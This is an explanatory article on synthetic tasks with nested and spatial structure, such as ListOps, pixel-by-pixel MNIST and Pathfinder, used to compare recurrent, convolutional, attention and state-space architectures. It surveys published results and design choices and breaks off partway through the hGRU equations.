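# Synthetic tasks with nested and spatial structure as tests of sequence architectures

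## What these tests are and the ideas they rely on

A sequence architecture is the design of a neural network that reads an ordered list of items, as distinct from the weights that a particular network acquires in training. Since the late 1980s researchers have compared such designs by training them on synthetic tasks. A program generates the examples, so whoever runs the test knows how each one is built and what the right answer is. Many of the tasks turn on nested or spatial structure. A nested one looks like this:

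`[MAX 2 [MIN 7 9 4] 1 [SM 8 5]]`

In the expression [MAX 2 [MIN 7 9 4] 1 [SM 8 5]], SM means "sum modulo 10", which adds the numbers and keeps the last digit. The inner operations come first. The minimum of 7, 9 and 4 is 4, and 8 plus 5 gives 3, so the answer is the largest of 2, 4, 1 and 3, which is 4. The network receives the symbols in order and has to output that final digit. To calculate it, the network must keep track of the MAX and its best value so far while it works out the MIN inside. Researchers train networks on many such expressions (the best-known set is ListOps) to learn whether an architecture can pick up a procedure for handling nested operations from the final answers alone.

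One spatial task reads a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit row by row from the top left corner, producing a list of 784 brightness values. Pixels that touch vertically are 28 places apart in this list, so a single downward pen stroke is scattered across it. The task tests whether a network can combine evidence from distant places without being built to treat the list as a square. The digits are real handwriting, so only the reading order is artificial. In Pathfinder, where the network must determine whether a dashed curve joins two marked points, a program also draws the images.

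Each item in such a list is a token, which can be a bracket, an operator, a digit, a pixel, or, in a language model, a word or piece of a word. The network turns every token into a vector of numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Some parts of the network process each position separately, and the rest move information between positions. The four main families of architecture differ in how they move this information.

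### How an early token reaches a late one

A recurrent network reads the tokens in order and keeps a state, a fixed-size vector that it recomputes at every step from the current token and the previous state. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, did this by copying the network's hidden units into "context units" and feeding them back in at the next step. The first pixel of the digit can therefore affect the reading of the last one only through 783 successive updates. Training compares the output with the right answer and sends an error signal back through the same steps, each of which multiplies the signal by some factor. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, explained that factors above 1 make the signal explode and factors below 1 make it vanish. A factor of 0.9 leaves less than 0.003% of the signal after a hundred steps. They introduced the LSTM, which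 adds memory cells, each connected to itself with a weight fixed at 1.0, so that the error signal inside a cell neither grows nor fades. Learned gates control when the network writes to a cell and when it reads from it.

Attention does away with the relay. In the transformer, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*, every token produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update one position, a layer takes the dot product of its query with the keys of the other positions, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and averages the values with those weights:

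$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the keys. Any token can reach any other in a single step, however far apart they are. The price is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, to roughly 615,000 per layer for the 784 pixels. The average also ignores order, so designers have to add a code for position to each token.

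A convolutional layer slides one small filter along the sequence and computes each output from a short window of neighbouring tokens. Each successive layer carries information a little further along the sequence. An output's receptive field is how far back it can draw information, and tokens beyond that limit have no influence on it. With a filter three tokens wide, each layer extends the receptive field by two tokens, so a network would need 392 layers to span the digit image. *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling* (Bai, Kolter and Koltun, 2018) used dilated filters, which skip positions and double the gap at every layer. Nine such layers give a receptive field of 1,023 tokens.

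State-space models (SSMs) are recurrent networks with a linear update. In the form that Gu, Goel and Ré (2021) gave in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*,

$$x_k = A x_{k-1} + B u_k, \qquad y_k = C x_k$$

where $u_k$ is the input at step $k$, $x_k$ the state and $y_k$ the output. Linearity allows the recurrence to be unrolled: an input from $j$ steps ago contributes exactly $CA^{j}B$ times its value. The whole computation then amounts to one convolution with a filter as long as the sequence, which hardware can evaluate in parallel during training, while the step-by-step form stays available for generating output cheaply. What survives of an early token depends on powers of $A$, so a careless choice of $A$ brings the fading back. Fixed matrices have a further drawback, in that every token gets the same treatment whatever it is. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*,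 showed the trouble with selective copying, a task in which the network must reproduce a few relevant tokens scattered at random among filler. Because the spacing changes from example to example, no fixed filter fits. Mamba makes $B$, $C$ and the step size depend on the current token, and gives up the convolution form in exchange.

These differences come from how the architectures use memory. Attention keeps the whole input, which takes more storage and computation. Recurrent networks and SSMs compress the past into a fixed-size state, so their performance depends on how well they compress it.

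### Inductive bias

A finite set of examples doesn't determine what a network should do with a new one. If the training expressions are never more than three operations deep, the rules "evaluate from the inside out" and "evaluate three levels and ignore anything deeper" both fit them perfectly. Whatever leads a learner to choose one of these rules over the other is its inductive bias. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the standard definition in 1980, quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from consistency with the training data. By this definition, a learner can't avoid having a bias, but the bias may not be helpful.

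Each family of architectures has inductive biases that follow from its structure. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) lists those of recurrent layers as sequentiality and the use of one rule at every time step. Convolutions favour combinations of neighbouring inputs. Bai and colleagues trained networks of about 70,000 weights on the digit images, then repeated the training with the pixels shuffled into a random order, the same for every image. Shuffling removes no information, but it separates neighbouring pixels. The convolutional network lost surprisingly little accuracy, falling from 99.0% to 97.2%, perhaps because its receptive field already covered the image. The GRU, a simplified relative of the LSTM, fell from 96.2% to 87.3%.

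### Can it represent, does it learn, does it generalise?

A single accuracy figure can blur three questions.

One question is whether the architecture could compute the answer with the best possible weights, which is a matter of expressivity. A proof can sometimes settle this without any training. *The Recurrent Transformer* (2026) gives copying a string of arbitrary length as an example of a task that is provably impossible for any model with finite memory, including SSMs. A state of $b$ bits has $2^b$ configurations, and there are $10^n$ strings of $n$ digits. Once the strings outnumber the configurations, two different strings leave the network in the same state, and it must then give both the same output. A large enough state would suffice for any fixed length, so in practice the question is often how large the model must be. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models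 for In-Context Learning* (2026) found that, on a regression task that requires selecting among earlier inputs, the SSM needed exponentially greater width than attention to reach the same rate of error.

An architecture may be able to represent a solution that training doesn't find. Bai and colleagues trained networks to reproduce ten random digits after a long stretch of zeros. Ten digits between 1 and 8 carry only thirty bits, which a recurrent state should have room for. But the LSTM's accuracy fell below 20% before the sequence length parameter reached 50, and the GRU's before it reached 200, while a convolutional network of the same size scored 100% at every length they tried. Initialization also affects what training finds. Gu and colleagues report that replacing a random matrix $A$ in an SSM with a specially derived one raised accuracy on sequential MNIST from 60% to 98%. The equations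 stayed the same, so the architecture could already represent the better solution.

Low scores on these tests are hard to interpret, as the LSTM's results on the "adding problem" show. The network reads a long list of numbers and must output the sum of the two that are marked. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's LSTM, with 93 weights, solved it on lists of at least 1,000 numbers after an average of 853,000 training sequences. Twenty-one years later, Bai and colleagues trained an LSTM of about 70,000 weights on lists of 600, and its final error was 0.164, barely better than the 0.1767 from always answering 1. The experiments differ in the range of the numbers, the version of the LSTM and the training method, any of which could explain the different outcomes. It would be wrong to conclude from the later result that LSTMs cannot add two distant numbers.

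These tests can also check whether a model's solution holds on inputs longer or more deeply nested than any in training. *On Subquadratic Architectures* (2026) reports a test on strings that consist of a run of one symbol followed by an equally long run of another, with training at length 128. All five models scored 1.000 at that length, so testing there alone would not have distinguished them. At length 2,048, the best model scored 0.983, and Mamba-2, a successor to Mamba, scored 0.241.

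### Why researchers generate the data

In this field, "probing" a network means testing it on a task rather than reading its internal activations. *Retrievit* (2026), for example, uses the phrase "synthetic tasks as probes".

One advantage of generated data is that a known procedure produces the answers, so they are known exactly. A model may fail on ordinary text because of grammar, vocabulary, missing facts or a wrong label, but a failure on the bracketed expression above has far fewer possible explanations.

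The difficulty of these tasks can also be adjusted, often one setting at a time. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber trained an LSTM to remember one symbol across 1,000 steps of random distractors. It needed 49,000 training sequences when the distractors were drawn from a pool of 1,000 symbols. With the same delay but a pool of only 50, each distractor appeared more often and the LSTM needed 203,000. This let them separate the effect of delay from the effect of repeated distraction, which would be very hard to do with sentences.

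Memorisation is also less of a worry with synthetic tasks. A benchmark's questions may already be in the training data of a model trained on much of the internet, but a program can keep generating new examples. Even the ten-digit copying task has about a billion possible inputs.

Finally, the tests take little compute. Full-size comparisons of architectures can involve billions of weights and trillions of tokens. In *Tasklets*, Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) needed about seven minutes on one graphics card for each training run, and about 134 hours for all 1,152 runs. This advantage matters only if small tests are informative about large models. *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026) cites earlier work in support of that for copying and recall, but it is an empirical claim, and the other three advantages would hold even if it were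 false.

### From Elman's networks to today's suites

Elman's first test was a stream of 3,000 bits in which every third bit was 1 if the two before it differed and 0 if they matched. A network with two hidden units had to predict each next bit. After 600 passes, its error dropped at every third bit, the only place where prediction was possible. A second stream mixed three consonants in random order, each followed by its own fixed vowels (*ba*, *dii*, *guuu*). The network predicted the vowels well and the consonants badly, since their order was random, but it did learn when a consonant was due. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) reported in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* that a network of the same design, trained on strings from a small artificial grammar, could learn to recognise that grammar perfectly.

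The distances in these early tests were short. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber lengthened them and showed how quickly the older methods failed. On a simple task of recalling the first symbol at the end, one standard training algorithm succeeded in up to 78% of trials with a delay of four steps and in none with a delay of ten. They also argued that a fair test should include no short-delay training examples from which a network could generalise, and should resist crude strategies. Several published benchmarks failed to meet the second requirement. Drawing weights at random until the network classified every training sequence correctly solved them faster than the algorithms proposed by the benchmarks' inventors.

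Researchers then tended to introduce new tasks alongside new architectures. Zuhri and colleagues trace copying and recall to the Neural Turing Machine, a network with an external memory, in 2014, and string reversal to LSTMs with added memory in 2015. Bai and colleagues used the accumulated tests to compare a convolutional network with recurrent networks on what they called the recurrent networks' "home turf", and the convolutional network mostly did better. In 2020 the Long Range Arena gathered six long-sequence tasks into a common benchmark. Synthetic tasks became a design tool with Mamba, when Gu and Dao used selective copying to decide what their architecture lacked.

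Earlier papers called the same reversal task "sequence reversal", "reverse" or "palindrome", and tested "copying" in ways that were not comparable. Tasklets, from November 2026, trains 24 architectures on 16 of these tasks under one setup, with models of 150,000 to 200,000 weights. Attention did best at recall. On state tracking, which means keeping a running result correct as each token changes it, the attention models and the linear recurrent models, including SSMs, scored near zero. The LSTM and the GRU, the oldest recurrent designs in the comparison, did far better.

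## Nested list operations: the ListOps experiments

Nangia and Bowman (2018) introduced ListOps to examine networks that choose their own parse trees. Researchers now use it more broadly to compare sequence architectures.

### Networks that choose their own trees

A parse tree records which items in a sequence belong together. In "I saw the man with the telescope", the phrase "with the telescope" can modify "the man" or "saw", and the two trees give the sentence different meanings. A tree-structured network follows such a tree from the bottom up, merging the vectors of two neighbours into one at each node until a single vector represents the whole sequence. The TreeLSTM merges them with an adapted LSTM cell.

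A separate parsing program usually supplies the trees. Latent tree models instead learn which items to merge, and their only feedback is whether the final answer was right. Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017), in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, studied two of them. RL-SPINN reads from left to right and at each step either puts the next word on a stack or merges the top two items. Gradients can't pass through these yes-or-no choices, so training uses reinforcement learning, which makes choices more likely when they lead to right answers. ST-Gumbel tries merging every adjacent pair, scores the results, keeps the best one and repeats until one vector is left. It is trained with an approximate gradient.

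Both models learned to judge whether one English sentence follows from another. On the harder of two datasets, ST-Gumbel scored 69.5% and a plain LSTM 69.1%. But ST-Gumbel's trees varied a great deal between training runs and matched linguists' trees about as often as chance would. In control runs, a tree-structured network scored 68.2% with trees from a conventional parser and 68.0% with random ones. Since good trees barely improved accuracy on this task, the bad trees were weak evidence about whether the models could learn good ones. Nangia and Bowman wanted a task on which the right tree matters.

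### The expressions and the memory they demand

ListOps has four operators: MAX, MIN, MED (the median) and SM (sum modulo 10). Each operator comes before its list, as in prefix notation. The ten possible answers are equally common, so random guessing scores 10%. The dataset has 90,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples. The network is not told what the operators or brackets mean.

A reader processing `[MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7 ] 0 ]` from left to right has a running maximum of 9 after the first two digits. At MIN, the reader has to remember both the MAX operator and the 9 while starting a second running result, which is 4 after the first digit and still 4 after the 7. When the inner list closes, its result becomes the next item of the outer list. Neither 4 nor 0 is greater than 9, so the answer is 9.

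Nangia and Bowman base their memory argument on the small, fixed amount of memory that each operation needs, such as room for the largest value so far. A left-to-right reader must hold that much for every operation still open, so its load grows in proportion to the depth. A network that has the parse tree avoids this, because each node covers a digit, a bracket or a partial list, and none of these takes more room in a deeper tree. The grouping within each list also matters. The reference trees build lists from the left, so MAX merges first with 2, then with 9, and so on. If they grouped from the right, the network would have to store the whole list before reaching the operation to apply.

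The argument is right about how the load grows, but it doesn't quite explain why an LSTM should fail at these depths. Except for MED, which needs a tally of digits, an open operation can be stored as one of three operators plus a running digit. That makes thirty possibilities, or about five bits. Ten open operations would take about fifty bits, which an LSTM with 1,024 values in its state should be able to hold. Nangia and Bowman accept that a very large recurrent network could in principle succeed on their data.

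### What the models scored

The ListOps experiments compared an LSTM trained without trees, a TreeLSTM given the correct trees, and the two latent tree models. Model size means the number of values in the vectors.

| Model | Source of the trees | Size | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | none | 128 | 73.3% |
| LSTM | none | 1,024 | 74.4% |
| TreeLSTM | correct trees supplied | 48 | 94.7% |
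| TreeLSTM | correct trees supplied | 128 | 98.7% |
| RL-SPINN | chosen by the model | 128 | 64.8% |
| ST-Gumbel | chosen by the model | 128 | 61.0% |

Making the LSTM eight times wider raised its accuracy by about one percentage point, which suggests that size was not its main problem. The latent tree models did worse than the LSTM, even though they could in principle have found the trees that made the task easy for the TreeLSTM. The table reports their best results. Over four runs with different random initializations, RL-SPINN averaged 60.7% and ST-Gumbel 57.6%, compared with 71.5% for the LSTM.

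Nangia and Bowman compared the models' trees with the correct ones using an F1 score, which measures how similarly two trees group items and reaches 100 when they are identical. RL-SPINN's four runs scored between 18.5 and 71.1, with an average of 39.8, and ST-Gumbel averaged 44.5. A fixed rule that always groups from the left would have scored 41.6, and random trees score 24.2. Separate runs of the same model agreed with each other at 30.8 for RL-SPINN and 32.3 for ST-Gumbel, compared with 30.1 for random trees. Nangia and Bowman argue that the models' accuracy was low because the part of the network that merges vectors can't learn its job while the trees keep changing. An LSTM doesn't have this problem because it always reads in the same order.

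A correct answer did not always come from a correct parse tree. One test expression opened with three nested sums. RL-SPINN wrongly merged the three operators first but still gave the right answer, 7, because the grouping of nested sums does not affect the total.

To test whether more data would help, Nangia and Bowman enlarged the training set to 240,000, then 540,000, then 990,000 examples and kept the same test set. The latent tree models improved more slowly than the LSTM and stayed far behind it. Nangia and Bowman concluded that these models may be incapable of learning to parse.

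### A gap the authors built in

Nangia and Bowman designed ListOps to make the performance gap between the sequential and the tree-structured network as large as they could. They required the TreeLSTM to do well at a small size and the LSTM to fail at ten times that size, after extensive tuning of both. Deeper trees widened the gap, so they used trees with an average depth of 9.6. That figure seems to count levels of the binary tree, where every list item adds a level, so fewer operations than that are open at once. They also chose simple operators, which widened the gap more than multiplication did.

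This made sense for their purpose, because a latent tree model's score is informative only if a network without trees does badly and a network with correct trees does well. But it limits what else we can conclude from the scores. The LSTM's 73% on ListOps isn't independent evidence about LSTMs, since the authors would have changed the data if the LSTM had scored 95%. The gap also depends on the chosen depth, the number of examples and the width of the network. The LSTM may not have evaluated 73% of the expressions properly either, because a network can score much higher than 10% by guessing from the outermost operator.

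These limits matter more now that researchers rank general-purpose architectures on ListOps, often in the longer version that belongs to the Long Range Arena.

### Training the parser properly

Within a year a latent tree model had solved the original dataset. Havrylov, Kruszewski and Joulin (2019), in *Cooperative Learning of Disjoint Syntax and Semantics*, kept ST-Gumbel's way of building trees and a standard TreeLSTM for merging. They argued that the two parts learn at different speeds, because the merging part gets a clean gradient while the parser's feedback is noisy. The merging part therefore adapts to whatever trees the parser produces at first, and the parser then gets little training signal toward better ones.

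Havrylov and colleagues made three main changes. First, they gave the parser and the merging network separate weights. Second, they compared the reward for each sampled tree with the reward for the tree the parser currently rated highest for the same expression, rather than with the average recent reward. Long expressions are harder and earn low rewards whatever the parser does, so comparing with the average punishes good merges in them. Third, they trained the parser with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that limits how far each update can move the parser. This allows several updates in a row, so the parser, which learns more slowly than the merging network, can keep pace.

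Over five runs the model averaged 99.2%, and the worst run reached 98.2%. Every one of the changes turned out to be necessary:

| Version of the model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three changes | 99.2% |
| Shared weights | 64.7% |
| Reward compared with a recent average | 67.5% |
| No PPO | 64.0% |

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affected the results. When the researchers replaced Adadelta with the more common Adam, the average fell to 73.0%, although the best of the five runs still scored 99.0%. A researcher who tried only one or two runs with Adam could easily have concluded that this design can't parse either. The earlier verdict on latent tree models therefore depended heavily on how people had trained them.

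Havrylov and colleagues also tested whether the model had learned the grammar. They trained it on expressions of up to 130 tokens, and it lost only a little accuracy on test expressions of 200 to 1,000 tokens. They then damaged test expressions by removing an operator or a closing bracket. The parser's final vectors were nearly identical for all valid expressions and mostly very different for damaged ones. Comparing a vector with that of one valid training expression distinguished valid from damaged expressions with 99.99% accuracy. A classifier using the merging network's vectors reached only 75%, so the model seems to encode the grammar mostly in the parser.

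The same model did not learn a grammar for English. On sentence tasks, its trees were nearly balanced regardless of the sentence, and two of four models trained on the harder entailment dataset ended up always grouping words from the left. ListOps had shown that the model could learn to parse when the task required it, but the English tasks did not require it.

### Building the procedure into the network

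Other researchers changed the architecture to suit nested evaluation. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Ordered Memory*, gave a recurrent network a memory that works like a stack. A stack makes it possible to set aside an unfinished operation when a new one opens and return to it when the new one closes. An attention mechanism controls how far down the stack to erase and write, and a separate cell combines lower results into higher ones. The attention weights are soft, so ordinary gradients can train them without reinforcement learning. Trees read off the memory operations aligned with the correct trees.

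Ordered Memory's reported accuracy on the original ListOps was 99.92%. *Ordered Memory Baselines* (2023) repeated the experiment and got 99.93%. With 20,000 training examples instead of 90,000, accuracy fell to 61.15%. That was still the best result among the models compared on the smaller set, including the latent TreeLSTM of Havrylov and colleagues. A stack-like memory makes the right procedure easier to learn, but the network evidently still needs tens of thousands of examples.

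*The Neural Data Router* (2021) adapts the transformer by using the same weights in every layer, so every operation is available at every step. A standard transformer has a fixed stack of layers, each with its own weights, so if layer 3 has learned to take a minimum, layer 5 can't do so without learning it separately. The Neural Data Router also has at least as many layers as the parse tree has levels, because otherwise one layer would have to perform several nested operations at once.

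The model also has a copy gate, which lets a position pass its vector on unchanged, so the outer MAX in the example can wait while the MIN is worked out. Its geometric attention favours the closest of the possible matches, which suits a closing bracket that has to find its own operator among several. The designers reported that the model worked on algorithmic tasks that require generalising to longer inputs.

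Petruzzellis, Testolin and Sperduti (2025), in *Learning neuro-symbolic convergent term rewriting systems*, went further by copying the structure of the hand procedure. One trained module, the Selector, finds an innermost expression such as `[MIN 4 7 ]`. A second, the Solver, computes its value, 4. A third, the Combiner, replaces the expression with the 4. The cycle repeats until one value is left. A faster version selects several innermost expressions at once. Across four kinds of formula, including list operations, the system significantly outperformed the Neural Data Router on examples harder than those in training.

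A high score is weaker evidence of learning when the designer supplies more of the procedure. A Solver that only sees flat lists never has to learn about nesting, because the loop around it handles that. This design is useful for evaluating expressions, but it provides weaker evidence about general-purpose architectures, since ListOps tested whether the LSTM could learn to handle nesting itself.

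### Deeper, longer and wider expressions

A test expression can be harder than those in training because it has more tokens, more levels of nesting or more items per list. Longer expressions often have deeper nesting and longer lists too, so the 1,000-token test of Havrylov and colleagues doesn't show separately how well their model handles deeper nesting.

*Beam Tree Recursive Cells* (2023), by Jishnu Ray Chowdhury and Cornelia Caragea, introduced training and test sets that control depth, reaching 20 levels in the hardest sets. Their model keeps several candidate trees instead of committing to one. Ordered Memory, the strongest competing model, performed respectably by the median of three runs, but one of the three had generalised very poorly to longer expressions. They repeated the training ten times and found that this happened often. Ordered Memory averaged 99.94% accuracy on expressions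 like those in training and between about 62% and 98% on the six harder sets. The beam tree model's average was much higher on the longer expressions.

The most systematic comparison is in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (Pert, Alrajeh and Russo, May 2026), which proposed a network that merges neighbouring vectors in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, until one is left. Eight tokens take three rounds and a thousand take ten. The network's design pushes its single merging operation towards being associative, meaning that merging A with B and then with C gives the same result as merging A with the result of merging B and C. If the operation is exactly associative, merging in pairs gives the same result as merging from left to right, but in far fewer steps.

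The pairing ignores the brackets. If an opening bracket and its operator count as one token, the first round on `[MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7 ] 0 ]` merges "[MAX" with 2, 9 with "[MIN", 4 with 7, and the inner closing bracket with 0. The vector for "9 [MIN" must encode the end of one list fragment and the start of another. The vector for "4 7" must keep both digits, because the operator that would reduce them to one is in a different pair. The network therefore has to represent broken pieces of expressions, which a TreeLSTM with the correct trees never does.

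Pert and colleagues trained every model on up to a million expressions of 5 to 40 tokens, with at most three levels of nesting and nine items per list. They tested on expressions with up to 200 tokens, five levels and fourteen items per list. Two of the comparison models are tree-structured networks that use the merging cell from Ordered Memory. BBT-GRC applies it in a balanced binary tree. RIR-GRC, also by Chowdhury and Caragea, splits the sequence into chunks and runs a tree-structured network inside each one. The transformers differ in how they mark position. ALiBi weakens attention as distance grows, the sinusoidal version adds a fixed wave pattern, and the third has no position code. The table gives accuracy averaged over the test lengths, after training on a million examples.

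| Model | Depth 3, 9 items | Depth 3, 14 items | Depth 5, 9 items | Depth 5, 14 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIR-GRC | 89.9% | 79.1% | 48.1% | 51.6% |
| BBT-GRC | 84.1% | 79.1% | 49.6% | 53.1% |
| Log-depth unit | 74.7% | 69.7% | 45.9% | 49.0% |
| Transformer, ALiBi | 68.2% | 63.3% | 39.0% | 41.7% |
| LSTM | 65.9% | 62.7% | 44.9% | 48.1% |
| Transformer, no position code | 37.3% | 37.6% | 29.9% | 32.5% |
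| Transformer, sinusoidal | 35.9% | 25.5% | 21.5% | 22.9% |

The second and fourth columns differ in depth but cover the same lengths and the same number of items. With two extra levels of nesting, scores fall by 27.5 points for RIR-GRC, 26 for BBT-GRC and 14.6 for the LSTM. RIR-GRC's 42-point drop from the first column to the third mixes length with depth, because the first column stops at 80 tokens and the others run to 200. Longer lists appear harmless at depth 5, where every model scores slightly higher with fourteen items than with nine. One possible reason is that an expression of a given length contains fewer operations when its lists are longer.

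No model in the table does well at depth 5, and the gaps between models narrow as the expressions get deeper. RIR-GRC leads the LSTM by 24 points in the easiest column and by 3.5 in the last. On the longest depth-3 expressions with nine items, the sinusoidal transformer scored 9.8%, which is chance level. The log-depth unit came third, though it had solved most of the simpler tasks in the same study perfectly. A training penalty for departures from associativity improved its ListOps scores. The unit also needed plenty of data to beat ALiBi, the better transformer, which was slightly ahead with 100,000 examples.

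These figures are also consistent with the 99% scores of earlier models, whose test sets resembled their training sets. Pert and colleagues trained on short, shallow expressions and tested mostly outside that range.

### Filling in the answers in any order

All of these models output only the final digit, which may be why they have trouble with deeper expressions. A network might handle them if it could write down each intermediate result before using it. *The Confidence Shortcut* (Kim and No, 2026) tests this idea with masked diffusion models, which start with an answer made entirely of blanks and fill them in one at a time, in any order. The usual policy is to fill the blank where the model is most confident.

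Kim and No required a value for every operation and counted an answer as correct only if all the values were right. For `[SM [MAX [MIN 2 5 ] 7 ] [MIN 3 8 ] ]` the answer is 2, 7, 3, 0. The first MIN gives 2, MAX gives 7, the second MIN gives 3, and the sum of 7 and 3 is 0 modulo 10. They compared the confidence policy with a layered one that fills in the innermost operations first. Under the layered policy the model would write the 2 and the 3, then the 7, then the 0. The inputs to each operation are visible before the model reaches it, and if they are right, only one simple step remains.

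The ListOps experiments used three methods to train a transformer with 11.9 million weights on 200,000 expressions nested one to five levels deep. Random masking blanks out answer positions at random. PAPL gives extra weight to positions where the model is already likely to be right. PUMA uses the model's own confidence to select the partial answers it trains on, so that training resembles the way the model will later fill in blanks.

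| Training method | Depth 5, confidence | Depth 5, layered | Depth 6, confidence | Depth 6, layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random masking | 99.6% | 99.6% | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| PAPL | 46.6% | 47.8% | 23.0% | 19.3% |
| PUMA | 83.0% | 78.2% | 20.3% | 18.3% |

Working from the inside out made little difference on ListOps. At depth 5, it raised PAPL's accuracy by about one point and lowered PUMA's by about five. But on long additions in the same study, filling in the digits from right to left, as people do by hand, restored PUMA's accuracy to 100%. On ListOps, the training method mattered much more than the order. Random masking reached 99.6% at depth 5, probably because it exposes the model to many different partial answers, while the two confidence-based methods lost a good deal of accuracy on the most deeply nested expressions.

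At depth 6, one level beyond training, accuracy fell to a third or less for all three methods under either policy, and at depth 7 none got more than 3.3% of the answers completely right. If each step under the layered policy required only one operation on visible values, depth 6 should have been easy. But the model also has to find those values, and in a deeper expression they may sit further from their operators and at positions the model has rarely used. The transformer learned a separate code for each position during training, which could well be part of the problem.

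## Images read as sequences: Pathfinder and pixel-by-pixel classification

Brackets in a ListOps expression mark which tokens belong together, but an image has no such markers. Pathfinder tests whether a network can tell that two dashes belong to the same curve by following the chain of dashes that links them. The task was designed for networks that receive the image as a two-dimensional grid, and researchers only later flattened the image into a sequence.

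### Curve tracing in people

The task comes from psychology. *Incremental grouping of image elements in vision* (Roelfsema and Houtkamp, 2011) reviews experiments in which people look at two winding curves and judge whether two points lie on the same one. The time they take rises linearly with the length of the curve, from tens of milliseconds for short curves to hundreds for long ones. Roelfsema and Houtkamp argue that the brain can't have a neuron for every possible curve, because there are more possible curves than neurons, so it has to build the answer from local links. If piece 1 is on the same curve as piece 2, and piece 2 is on the same curve as piece 3, then pieces 1 and 3 are on the same curve.

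Recordings from monkeys fit this account. About 40 milliseconds after the image appears, neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to any piece of curve in their part of the image. After about 140 milliseconds, the response to the curve the monkey is tracing rises above the response to the other curve. The rise comes later for neurons further along the curve, which suggests that the extra activity spreads from one end to the other.

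People trace a curve more slowly when other curves are close to it. According to Jeurissen, Self and Roelfsema, in *Serial grouping of 2D-image regions with object-based attention in humans*, tracing takes about the same time whether the curve is viewed from near or far, because moving closer lengthens the curve in the visual field but also widens the gap to its neighbours. They think neurons with large receptive fields do the tracing where curves are far apart, and neurons with small receptive fields take over where curves are close together.

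### How the program draws an image

Linsley, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units*, turned curve tracing into a training task. The network has to say whether a dashed path joins two white circles. The program draws each image in four steps:

1. It places an invisible circle at random on a black canvas of 150 by 150 pixels and draws a line through its centre at a random angle. Two paths start where the line cuts the circle.
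2. It adds dashes to the two paths in turn until each has 6, 9 or 14. Each dash turns by a random angle from the one before, and small turns are likelier than large ones.
3. It adds distractor paths, each a third as long, until the image holds 150 dashes.
4. For a "yes" image, it puts white circles at both ends of one path. For a "no" image, it puts one white circle at an end of each path.

If a new dash would touch an existing one or come too close, the program discards it and tries again.

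Several of these details block shortcuts. Without the invisible circle, the two paths could start anywhere, so the white circles would tend to be further apart in "no" images and a network could answer from the distance between them. Every "yes" image also contains a second full-length path with no white circles on it, so the dashes look the same in both kinds of image and a network can't answer by finding a loose end or a lone circle.

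Longer paths are harder mainly because they can take many more shapes. If each dash could turn in only three ways, a path of 6 dashes would have 243 possible shapes and a path of 14 would have about 1.6 million. The distractors also change with path length. An image with 150 dashes in total has room for 69 two-dash distractors when the paths have 6 dashes, but only about 26 distractors, each more than twice as long, when the paths have 14.

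Linsley and colleagues generated a million different images for each length and trained on 900,000 of them.

### What the networks scored

Most of the networks Linsley and colleagues tested differed only in their middle stage. Each of these began with a layer of 25 small filters, preset to respond mainly to edges at various angles, and ended with a stage that turned the middle stage's output into a yes or no.

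Fifteen versions were feedforward networks, which pass the image through their layers once. They had one, three or five convolutional layers. Some used plain filters 10, 15 or 20 pixels across. Others used dilated filters or a "non-local" operation, which is closely related to attention and gives every position direct access to every other.

The one-layer networks did best on 6-dash paths and were at chance on 9 and 14. All the three-layer networks except the one with the smallest filters could handle 9 dashes, but none could handle 14. Of the five-layer networks, only the one with the largest filters came close to solving 14, and it learned slowly. Dilated filters and the non-local operation made no clear difference. Since the non-local operation removes the problem of distance, the networks evidently also had trouble working out which dashes lead from one circle to the other.

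Linsley and colleagues then tried much larger networks. Some were residual networks (ResNets), which add each block's input to its output, making very deep networks trainable. The others, FCN, U-Net and SegNet, were designed to label every pixel in an image. The table compares them all with the hGRU, the recurrent network that Linsley and colleagues proposed.

| Network | Weights, relative to the hGRU | Result on 14-dash paths |
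|---|---|---|
| hGRU, one layer, eight steps | 1 | solved |
| Convolutional, one layer | 1 to 10 | chance |
| Convolutional, five layers, largest filters | 1 to 10 | nearly solved |
| ResNet-152 | nearly 1,000 | solved |
| FCN | 200 | solved |
| U-Net | more than 350 | solved |
| SegNet | 400 | solved |

ResNets with 18 and 50 layers failed, as did a ResNet-152 cut to half its weights. A U-Net cut to a fifth of its weights still succeeded, but it had more than ten times as many weights as the hGRU.

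Feedforward networks can solve Pathfinder if they are large enough, but the hGRU needs far fewer weights. The same group designed the task and the network, and both grew out of the same research on vision.

### How activity spreads in the hGRU

The hGRU (horizontal gated recurrent unit) is recurrent, but it receives the whole image at every step instead of one pixel at a time. It keeps a grid of units, with 25 at each position, and each unit updates its value at every step using its neighbours in a 15-by-15 window. It is named after horizontal connections, which link neurons within one area of the visual cortex.

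Without its gates, one step looks like this:

$$H^{(1)}_t=\tanh\left(X-(W*H^{(2)}_{t-1})(\alpha H^{(2)}_{t-1}+\mu)\right)$$

$$H^{(2)}_t=\tanh\left(\kappa H^{(1)}_t+\beta\,(W*H^{(1)}_t)+\omega H^{(1)}_t\,(W*H^{(1)}_t)\right)$$

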